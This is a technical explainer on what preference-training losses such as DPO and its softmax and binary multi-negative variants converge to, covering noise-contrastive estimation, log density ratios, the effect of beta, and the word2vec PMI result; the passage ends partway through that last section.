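# What preference training with many sampled negatives optimizes

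## The losses, and two ways of making the data

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, usually after pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Developers show the model several responses to the same prompt, some marked as better and some as worse, and adjust it to produce the better kind more often. One widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO compares one better response with one worse response. Several newer methods compare one better response with many worse ones, often sampled from the model being trained. These methods train models toward different outcomes, and the loss formula alone does not determine the outcome.

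A language model gives a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy* and write it $\pi(y\mid x)$. In preference training, the loss measures how far $\pi$ has moved from a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whose parameters stay fixed. The reference policy is typically a copy of the initial policy, as Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*.

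A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ (the positive) and a rejected response $y^-$ (the negative). In an example from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The preferred response gives buses as the most popular choice historically, with the caveat that the responder has no current data. The rejected one states that 55% of commuters drive and 10% walk, figures the model may well have made up. With several negatives, the pair becomes one $y^+$ and a list $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$. The positives come from a distribution $p^+(y\mid x)$ and the negatives from a distribution $q(y\mid x)$, the negative sampler.

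### From a reward to a score

DPO starts from the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first trains a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives each response a number for its quality, and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

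Both terms are averages over the same draws from $\pi$ and combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximization into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, in which $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

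With this definition, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, the solution is $\pi^*$.

As a recipe this is not much use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

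$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

They then assume that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$; this is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt matters, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

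$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(f(x,y^+)-f(x,y^-)\big),\qquad f(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The quantity $f$ is the *score*, which the DPO literature calls the implicit reward. A response's score is positive if the policy gives it more probability than the reference does, and negative if the policy gives it less. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as $f$ for exactly one policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

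The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the policy has to change to open a given gap between the scores of two responses. A gap of 1 requires multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

### One positive against K negatives

There are two standard ways to extend this to $K$ negatives. The *softmax loss* treats the $K+1$ responses as a line-up and asks for the positive:

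$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{e^{f(x,y^+)}}{e^{f(x,y^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f(x,y^-_i)}}.$$

When $K=1$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{f(x,y^+)}$ gives $1/(1+e^{-(f(x,y^+)-f(x,y^-))})$. This is $\sigma(f(x,y^+)-f(x,y^-))$, so the softmax loss with one negative is the DPO loss.

Several groups have arrived at this formula in different ways. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended DPO's choice model from pairs to lists to train a language model to pick the item a user will choose next from a list of candidates. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, started from the task of identifying which response came from an ideal policy when the rest came from the reference. Their general loss spreads the label over all the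 candidates according to their rewards, and it reduces to the softmax loss when the best candidate gets the whole label. Both papers use $K$ for the total number of candidates, so their $K=2$ is $K=1$ here. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the same reduction to DPO for a group of two responses.

The *binary loss* drops the line-up. It takes each response separately and asks whether it is a positive or a negative:

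$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(f(x,y^+)\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(-f(x,y^-_i)\big)\right].$$

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the one-negative form for data in which users give single responses a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They show that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pair. With $a=f(x,y^+)$ and $b=-f(x,y^-)$, the product $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})$ equals $1+e^{-(a+b)}$ plus two positive terms, so $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b)$ exceeds $-\log\sigma(a+b)$. Lowering the binary loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, but this does not imply that the same policy minimizes both.

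The softmax and binary losses differ most plainly in how they respond to a constant added to every score for a prompt. Adding 5 leaves the softmax loss unchanged, because the factor $e^5$ cancels, but it changes the binary loss, which compares each score with zero rather than with the other scores. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from the scores before applying the binary loss, which brings it closer to the DPO loss.

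The gradients show the same thing. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every score is zero. With eight negatives, the softmax loss pushes the positive's score up with weight 8/9 and each negative's score down with weight 1/9, so the total downward weight is also 8/9. The binary loss pushes the positive's score up with weight 1/2 and each negative's score down with weight 1/2, so the total downward weight is 4, eight times the upward weight.

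Both losses are older than preference training. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed them for models that learn to predict a word from its context by distinguishing the true word from $K$ sampled ones, a technique called noise-contrastive estimation. They call the softmax loss the ranking objective. Their binary objective corrects for the number of negatives, in effect using $\sigma(f-\log K)$ where the uncorrected binary loss above uses $\sigma(f)$.

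Some methods with "multi-negative" in their names use a different kind of loss. Nguyen, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Negative Preference*, train a model to match names in historical newspapers to entries in a knowledge base. They compare the right entry with every wrong candidate by averaging ordinary DPO terms, one per pair, with each log-probability divided by the length of the response and no softmax over the candidates. In such an average, the push on a negative depends only on its own gap to the positive, whereas in the softmax loss the negatives share a single push and those with higher scores receive more of it.

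It is hard to tell from the available comparisons whether that difference matters much in practice. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a softmax loss and another with DPO terms averaged over all pairs in groups of eight responses. The softmax version averaged 63.0% over six benchmarks and the pairwise version 57.8%. But the softmax version also had a reward-dependent margin in its score and was trained only on problems that the model got wrong at least half the time, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone.

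### Source labels and comparison labels

Neither loss contains $p^+$ or $q$. Each takes a positive and some negatives as input, regardless of how developers obtain them. There are two quite different ways to do so.

With *source labels*, the positives and negatives come independently from two different distributions, and the label records only which one a response came from. SPIN, the method of Chen, Deng and colleagues, is the standard example. It uses the human-written answers from a supervised fine-tuning dataset as positives and the current model's answers to the same prompts as negatives. SPIN doesn't compare the two, so a model sample that is better than the human answer still counts as a negative. After each round of training, the new model becomes both the sampler of negatives and the reference policy, so $q$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same at the start of every round.

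SPIN's loss is the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ written for $\beta$, but it was derived from a game in which one player tries to tell human answers from model answers. The logistic function was chosen because a linear loss would let the scores grow without bound. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) presents SPIN as DPO with the winner taken from real data and the loser from the previous policy, and *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) implements it that way. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) presents a variant that still compares annotated responses with the model's own generations.

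Source labels can be made without a human. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the makers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently chose to take the preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. This assumes that the large model is better on average, in which case the labels are informative even if some are wrong.

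With *comparison labels*, all the candidates come from one sampler and a judge picks the winner. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO for this kind of data, which they describe as two responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and compared by a person. The judge can also be a model or an automatic check. In their experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four completions for each of 25,000 openings, rated them with a sentiment classifier, and formed six pairs from each set of four. In *CroCo* (2026), a method for multilingual models, the policy generates the candidates and a separate reward model scores them to form a pair. Zhang and Stratos draw eight solutions to a problem from the most recent policy and check the final answers automatically. They then use each solution with the top reward as a positive and all the solutions with lower rewards as its negatives.

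Some popular datasets fit the definition only loosely. Lambert describes collections in which a strong model rates responses from a pool of other models. If every candidate came from the same random mixture of those models, the mixture would count as one sampler. But if each of several fixed models always contributes one response, the candidates for a prompt don't come from a single distribution.

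The important difference is whether the positive and the negatives are independent given the prompt. Under source labels they are. Takahashi and colleagues formalize this setting with one dataset drawn from $p^+$ and another from the distribution of rejected responses, both for the same prompts. Under comparison labels, the winner and the losers come from the same draw and depend on each other. If a judge never prefers B to A, for example, a winning B means that the loser was also a B. The distribution of winners also depends on the sampler, because a judge can only choose among the sampled responses.

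The two settings are easy to confuse because the loss looks the same in both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) begins with comparison labels and later assumes, for simplicity, that winners and losers come independently from two distributions, which describes source labels. A result that relies on this assumption needs a separate argument before it applies to comparison labels. The analysis of what training converges to depends throughout on which kind of data is used.

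### One prompt, two answers

The smallest example that shows all this has one prompt and two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The positives, or preferred answers, follow the distribution (0.8, 0.2), as they would if people wrote them and 80% answered A. The odds of A to B among the positives are therefore 4 to 1.

For comparison labels, the example needs a judge instead of writers. Suppose the judge picks A four times out of five when shown one A and one B, and that either candidate can win when both are the same. The preference is still 4 to 1, but the data change because some pairs are identical. Two draws from (0.5, 0.5) are both A a quarter of the time, both B a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. A therefore wins 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of the comparisons, not 80%.

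The table gives the share of each kind of pair with one negative, for the even sampler and for a sampler that already favours A by 4 to 1.

| Positive, negative | Source labels, q = (0.5, 0.5) | Comparison labels, q = (0.5, 0.5) | Source labels, q = (0.8, 0.2) | Comparison labels, q = (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| B, A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
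| B, B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A pair of identical answers contributes no gradient to the DPO loss, because the two scores cancel. Mixed pairs occur equally often under both kinds of label with the even sampler, but not with the other one. If a sampler follows the policy, the frequencies of these pairs change as the policy does.

Let $a$ be the probability the policy gives A. Then $f(A)=\beta\log(2a)$ and $f(B)=\beta\log(2(1-a))$, so the gap between the two scores is $\beta\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the policy's odds of A. Those odds start at 1 to 1. What odds does the trained policy end with, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any value of $a$?

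## Why the score converges to a log density ratio

With source labels and the even sampler, the policy ends with odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favour of A. For one negative, this follows from the table above. A is the positive and B the negative in 40% of pairs, and the reverse holds in 10%, so the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(f(A)-f(B))=0.8$, which makes the gap between the two scores $\log 4$. The gap is also $\beta$ times the log of the policy's odds, so the odds are $4^{1/\beta}$. The same reasoning, which comes from noise-contrastive estimation, extends to any number of negatives and answers.

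### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) introduced the method for models that give every outcome a positive weight but whose weights do not sum to one. Dividing each weight by the total, called the *normalizer*, would give probabilities, but for images or text the total is usually impractical to compute.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, but it fails if the normalizer is left out. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) shows this with a bell curve of unknown width $\sigma$ (here a number, not the logistic function). Without its normalizer, the curve gives a data point $z$ the weight $e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$. This weight grows with $\sigma$, so the best fit is an infinitely wide curve, whatever the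 data.

Noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier instead. Its inputs are real samples, from the unknown distribution $p^+$, and artificial samples, from a known distribution $q$. To separate them well, the classifier has to learn how the two distributions differ, and anyone who knows $q$ and the difference also knows $p^+$. As Gutmann and colleagues write it,

$$\log q + (\log p^+ - \log q) = \log p^+.$$

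Take the binary loss with one noise sample for each real one, and look at a single response $y$. It turns up as a positive with probability $p^+(y)$ and as a negative with probability $q(y)$, so its contribution to the average loss is

$$-p^+(y)\log\sigma(f(y)) - q(y)\log\sigma(-f(y)).$$

The derivative with respect to $f(y)$ is $-p^+(y)\,[1-\sigma(f(y))]+q(y)\,\sigma(f(y))$. It is zero when

$$\sigma(f(y))=\frac{p^+(y)}{p^+(y)+q(y)},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad f(y)=\log\frac{p^+(y)}{q(y)}.$$

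The best score is therefore the log density ratio. Nothing in the calculation required a formula for either distribution, only samples from both.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that with unlimited data this is the only optimum, provided $q$ is positive wherever $p^+$ is. The estimated probabilities sum to one at this optimum without being constrained to, because $q$ is already a proper distribution and fixes the scale. In one test, they fitted a five-dimensional Gaussian with an unknown normalizing factor, estimating the log of that factor as a sixteenth parameter alongside the 15 for the shape. Maximum likelihood can't do this, because raising the factor would raise the likelihood without limit.

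### Picking the positive out of K + 1 candidates

With the softmax loss, the classifier instead has to identify the positive among the sampled negatives. If the labels record which source each candidate came from, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that each candidate is the positive.

Shuffle the candidates and call them $y_0,\dots,y_K$. Before anyone looks at them, each has probability $1/(K+1)$ of being the positive. If candidate $i$ is the positive, it came from $p^+$ and all the others came independently from $q$, so the probability of the whole line-up is

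$$p^+(y_i)\prod_{j\neq i}q(y_j)=\frac{p^+(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\prod_{j=0}^{K}q(y_j).$$

The second form multiplies and divides by $q(y_i)$, so that the product runs over every candidate and no longer depends on $i$. Bayes' rule divides this expression by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. The product cancels, as does the factor $1/(K+1)$, and what is left is

$$P(i\text{ is the positive}\mid y_0,\dots,y_K)=\frac{p^+(y_i)/q(y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}p^+(y_j)/q(y_j)}.$$

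In the two-answer example with the even sampler, the ratio $p^+/q$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. For a line-up of one A and two Bs, the formula gives A a probability of 1.6/2.4, or two thirds, of being the positive, and each B a probability of one sixth. We can check this by computing the probability of drawing the line-up with each answer as the positive, which is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 for each B. Dividing by the total, 0.3, again gives two thirds and one sixth.

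The softmax loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true positive. Let $\rho$ be the correct probabilities above and $s$ the model's probabilities, $e^{f(y_i)}/\sum_j e^{f(y_j)}$. For each line-up, the expected loss is $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,s)$ plus a term that does not depend on the model. The divergence is zero only when $s=\rho$, so the best score gives $s=\rho$ on every line-up that can occur.

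Now take any two responses $y$ and $y'$ in the same line-up and divide their probabilities. The sums cancel, leaving

$$e^{f(y)-f(y')}=\frac{p^+(y)/q(y)}{p^+(y')/q(y')}.$$

It follows that $f(y)$ and $\log(p^+(y)/q(y))$ differ by the same amount for every response to the prompt:

$$f(x,y)=\log\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The softmax loss does not determine the constant $c(x)$, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The argument holds for every $K \ge 1$, since it needs only candidate sets that contain both responses. More negatives make the task harder and affect how quickly the estimate improves with data, but they do not change the optimum.

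Ma and Collins use the same posterior in their proof for word prediction. Chen and colleagues derive it for language-model responses in *Noise Contrastive Alignment*. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) takes the same approach to derive DPO, treating the preferred response as a real observation and the rejected one as noise.

### From the score to the policy

In preference training the score is not a free function. It is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the optimum has to satisfy

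$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the target distribution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, $c(x)$ can take only one value. Pan and colleagues state this formula for the DPO loss, and the derivation above extends it to the softmax loss with any number of negatives.

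The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The target odds of A to B are the reference odds times $\left(\frac{\text{odds among the positives}}{\text{odds among the negatives}}\right)^{1/\beta}$. In the example, the target odds are $1\times(4/1)^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Power 1/β | Target odds of A to B | Target probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |
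| 0.5 | 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.999999 |

If the negatives come from (0.8, 0.2) instead, the same distribution as the positives, the ratio is 1 for both answers and the target is the reference policy for every $\beta$. Each kind of mixed pair then makes up 16% of the data, as the earlier table shows, so the pairs favour neither answer.

In the simplest case, the negatives come from the reference policy and $\beta=1$. Then $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference cancels against the denominator and the target is $p^+$. Supervised fine-tuning on the positives has the same target, because it minimizes the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the positives, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant and is lowest at $\pi=p^+$. So with unlimited data and capacity, the negatives don't change the final policy.

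The negatives can still matter for a model that can't represent $p^+$ exactly. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument for image generators in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*. Maximum likelihood severely penalizes a model for giving a real image almost no probability, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, which can produce blurry images. They trained such models with the binary loss, using the models' own samples as negatives, and proved that the target is the data distribution when $\beta=1$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, their method reduced a model's Fréchet inception distance from 1.85 to 1.30, where a lower value means the generated images are closer to real ones. Further maximum-likelihood training did not help. But the improvement took many rounds, and they typically used $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so it doesn't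 test the $\beta=1$ case.

They used a small $\beta$ for numerical reasons. The log-probability of an image or a long text is a sum over many parts, and its magnitude can reach the thousands. At that size, $\sigma$ is so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying by a small $\beta$ brings the scores into a useful range, but it also changes the target.

### Going past the positives

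With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the target for general $\beta$ is proportional to $(p^+)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is below 1, the power on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is negative. The policy then moves from the reference past the positives, which Zheng and colleagues call overshooting. The target is proportional to $(p^+)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at $\beta=0.5$ and to $(p^+)^{10}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,9}$ at $\beta=0.1$, DPO's original default.

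As $\beta$ falls toward zero, the target concentrates on whichever response has the highest ratio $p^+/q$, however rare it is among the positives. With the even reference, that response is also the most common positive, so lowering $\beta$ gives a sharper version of $p^+$. With other references, the result can be very different. Suppose that the reference gives A a probability of 0.99 and that 95% of the positives are A. B is then five times as common among the positives as in the reference. At $\beta=1$ the policy learns to answer B 5% of the time, which matches the positives. At $\beta=0.5$ it answers B about 22% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ the odds are about 149,000 to 1 in favour of B.

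The same exponent affects the method of Chen and colleagues. Their theorem defines the score without a $\beta$, and its target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is an explicit reward and $\alpha$ a temperature. But their implementation multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$, which defaults to 0.01. Substituting that score into the optimum gives a target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, which is far more extreme than the theorem's.

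The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the central formula comes from the score. If the score were $\beta\log\pi$, with no reference, the target would be proportional to $(p^+/q)^{1/\beta}$ alone. A garbled string equally rare among positives and negatives would have a ratio of 1, so it would get as much probability as a fluent sentence equally common in both. Chen and colleagues tried this variant. With the usual score, their softmax method raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 6.45 to 7.63 on MT-bench, a test in which a strong model grades answers out of ten. Without the reference, the model reached only 4.65, and the policy's divergence from the starting model was about nine times as large. The responses in their data had reward ratings instead of source labels, so the formula applies only loosely, but the result went in the direction it predicts.

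A cleaner check comes from Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, who use the formula in reverse. They suppose that the positives come from the reference policy and ask which negatives would lead DPO to a chosen policy $\pi^*$. Setting $p^+=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and solving for $q$ gives

$$q(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=1$, an even mix of positives can teach the even reference to prefer A by 4 to 1 if 80% of the negatives are B. Won and colleagues tested this approach on small artificial distributions, with negatives built from the formula for $\beta=1$. DPO converged to $\pi^*$ and came closer to it than four other preference losses. When they trained with the score $\log\pi$ instead, the policy converged to the normalized ratio $p^+/q$, as expected without the reference factor.

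### When the normalizer depends on the prompt

The score converges to the log density ratio exactly under the binary loss, but only up to a constant for each prompt under the softmax loss. In a conditional model, which has a separate distribution for every prompt, this small difference can determine whether training recovers the right distribution.

Ma and Collins study models of the form $p(y\mid x)=e^{s(x,y)}/Z(x)$, where $s$ is a trainable function and $Z(x)$ is the normalizer. They subtract $\log q$ from $s$ before applying either loss, so that $s$ learns $\log p^+$. They call a method consistent if its estimate converges to the true distribution as the data grow. If some setting of the parameters makes the model match the true distribution, the softmax loss is consistent for any fixed $K\ge1$, even if $Z(x)$ differs between prompts. The proof for the binary loss also requires $Z(x)$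 to be the same constant for all prompts, though training can adjust that constant.

That requirement is strong because it imposes one equation per prompt, while the model has a fixed number of parameters. When the prompts are sequences of preceding words, the number of equations grows exponentially with their length.

Their counterexample has two equally common prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The model has two adjustable weights: $\theta_1$ for the pair $(x_1,y_1)$ and $\theta_2$ for each of the other three pairs. The true values are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 3$. For $x_1$ the normalizer is 1 + 3 = 4, so $y_1$ has probability 1/4 and $y_2$ has probability 3/4. For $x_2$ it is 3 + 3 = 6, so each answer has probability 1/2. Each answer is equally likely to be drawn as a negative.

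The best binary classifier needs the ratio $p^+/q$ for each pair, which is 1/2 for $(x_1,y_1)$, 3/2 for $(x_1,y_2)$, and 1 for both answers to $x_2$. But the model has a single weight for the last three pairs, so it cannot fit 3/2, 1 and 1 separately. Minimizing the loss sets that weight to their average, 7/6. The recovered odds of $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x_1$ are then (1/2) ÷ (7/6) = 3/7 instead of the true 1/3. More data or more negatives would not correct this. The softmax loss does recover the true odds, because it compares answers only within a prompt. For $x_2$ the two weights are equal and cancel, so only the data for $x_1$ determine $\theta_1/\theta_2$, which is then 1/3.

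In larger experiments by Ma and Collins, the binary loss did worse than the softmax loss on artificial data where the normalizer varied. It left a divergence from the true distribution of 0.19 with 100 possible inputs and 0.26 with 400. The order reversed on real text, where they trained recurrent neural networks to predict the next word and measured perplexity (lower is better). With 1,600 negatives per example, the smallest network reached 104.8 with the binary loss, 110.6 with the softmax loss and 111.5 with maximum likelihood. They infer that the networks were flexible enough to keep $Z(x)$ roughly constant by themselves.

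A language model used as a policy avoids this problem when $\beta=1$ and the negatives come from the reference policy, because its probabilities sum to one for every prompt by construction. The binary loss with one negative is minimized when $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so $\pi=p^+$, and a normalized policy can satisfy this for all prompts at once. The counterexample also disappears, because if the model divides its weights by their total for each prompt before computing the score, both answers to $x_2$ get probability 1/2, and the binary loss recovers 1/3.

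For other values of $\beta$, the binary loss would be minimized by $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(p^+/q)^{1/\beta}$, but the right-hand side generally does not sum to one, and there is no normalizing constant to correct it. In the two-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, it gives 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28 for A and 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 for B. These total 1.36, so no policy can match them. The normalized policy that minimizes the binary loss has odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of A, while the softmax loss gives 16 to 1.

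This holds beyond the example. With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the exact density ratio averages 1 over the negatives, because $\sum_y q(y)\,p^+(y)/q(y)=1$. The policy's score instead averages $\sum_y \pi(y)^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\beta}$, which for $\beta$ between 0 and 1 is below 1 unless the policy equals the reference. Training with the binary loss can therefore reach the ideal score only when $p^+=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and there is nothing to learn.

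Zheng and colleagues allow for this by giving the negatives a weight $\alpha$ in the loss, unrelated to the temperature above. They prove that the overshooting target is the optimum "for certain $\alpha$". The weight adds $-\log\alpha$ to the ideal score, and in the example $\alpha=\sqrt{1.36}\approx1.17$ brings the total back to one. But a second prompt, for which the reference already matches the positives, would require $\alpha=1$, so no single weight works for both prompts. Ma and Collins identified this difficulty. The central formula is therefore exact for the softmax loss at any $\beta$, but it is exact for the binary loss only when a normalized policy can reach the required scores.

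### What the derivation assumes

For the ratio $p^+/q$ to be defined for every response, $q$ must be positive wherever $p^+$ is. As an extreme case, Gutmann and Hyvärinen note that noise containing only negative numbers cannot be used to estimate a distribution over positive numbers. If a response appears among the positives but never among the negatives, raising its score always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. If it appears in neither, the softmax loss does not determine its probability. The policy could scale down the probabilities of all sampled responses by the same factor and move the freed probability to such responses without changing any difference between sampled scores.

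A language model gives every response some probability, so negatives sampled from one meet the condition in principle. Common sampling settings break this condition by discarding unlikely words. Even without those settings, the model will almost never sample a particular 200-word answer written by a person, so the trained policy must generalize from similar responses to assign that answer a ratio.

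The derivation also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent the target for all prompts at once. When $\beta$ is small, the target may be very far from both the reference and the positives, so a model that can imitate the positives may still be unable to represent it.

Independence is needed at only one step, to write the probability of a line-up as a product of one factor from $p^+$ and $K$ factors from $q$. Source labels satisfy this by definition, so each response has a single number, its density ratio, that determines how it fares against every other response. Comparison labels do not guarantee such a number. For pairs, *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the DPO optimum as the reference odds times the $1/\beta$ power of the odds that one response beats the other. But with three responses, a judge might prefer A to B, B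 to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO still has a unique optimum for general preferences and samplers, but it can usually be given only as the solution to an equation, not as an explicit formula.

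## The log K shift and pointwise mutual information

The score from the binary loss equals the log density ratio only when each positive comes with one negative. With $K$ negatives, a response $y$ turns up as a negative $K$ times as often, and its contribution to the average loss becomes

$$-p^+(y)\log\sigma(f(y)) - K\,q(y)\log\sigma(-f(y)).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, as with one negative, gives the best score:

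$$f(y)=\log\frac{p^+(y)}{q(y)}-\log K.$$

The extra term reflects how rare positives are in the data. If four out of five responses are negatives, a response equally common in both groups has a one-in-five chance of being a positive, so its log odds are $-\log 4$.

### Levy and Goldberg's result for word2vec

This formula became well known through word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Word2vec scores a word $w$ and a nearby context word $c$ by the dot product of their vectors. It applies the binary loss, with pairs from real text as positives and $K$ randomly drawn context words per pair as negatives. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced this method, called *negative sampling*, as a simplification of noise-contrastive estimation that needs only the noise samples and not their numerical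 probabilities.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the dot products converge to. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the counts for each word alone, and $|D|$ the total number of pairs. Training draws $K$ negatives for each of the $\#(w)$ occurrences of $w$, and a fraction $\#(c)/|D|$ of them are $c$. The pair therefore appears $\#(w,c)$ times as a positive and, on average, $K\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times as a negative. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

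$$f(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log K.$$

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the word and the context, estimated from counts:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)}.$$

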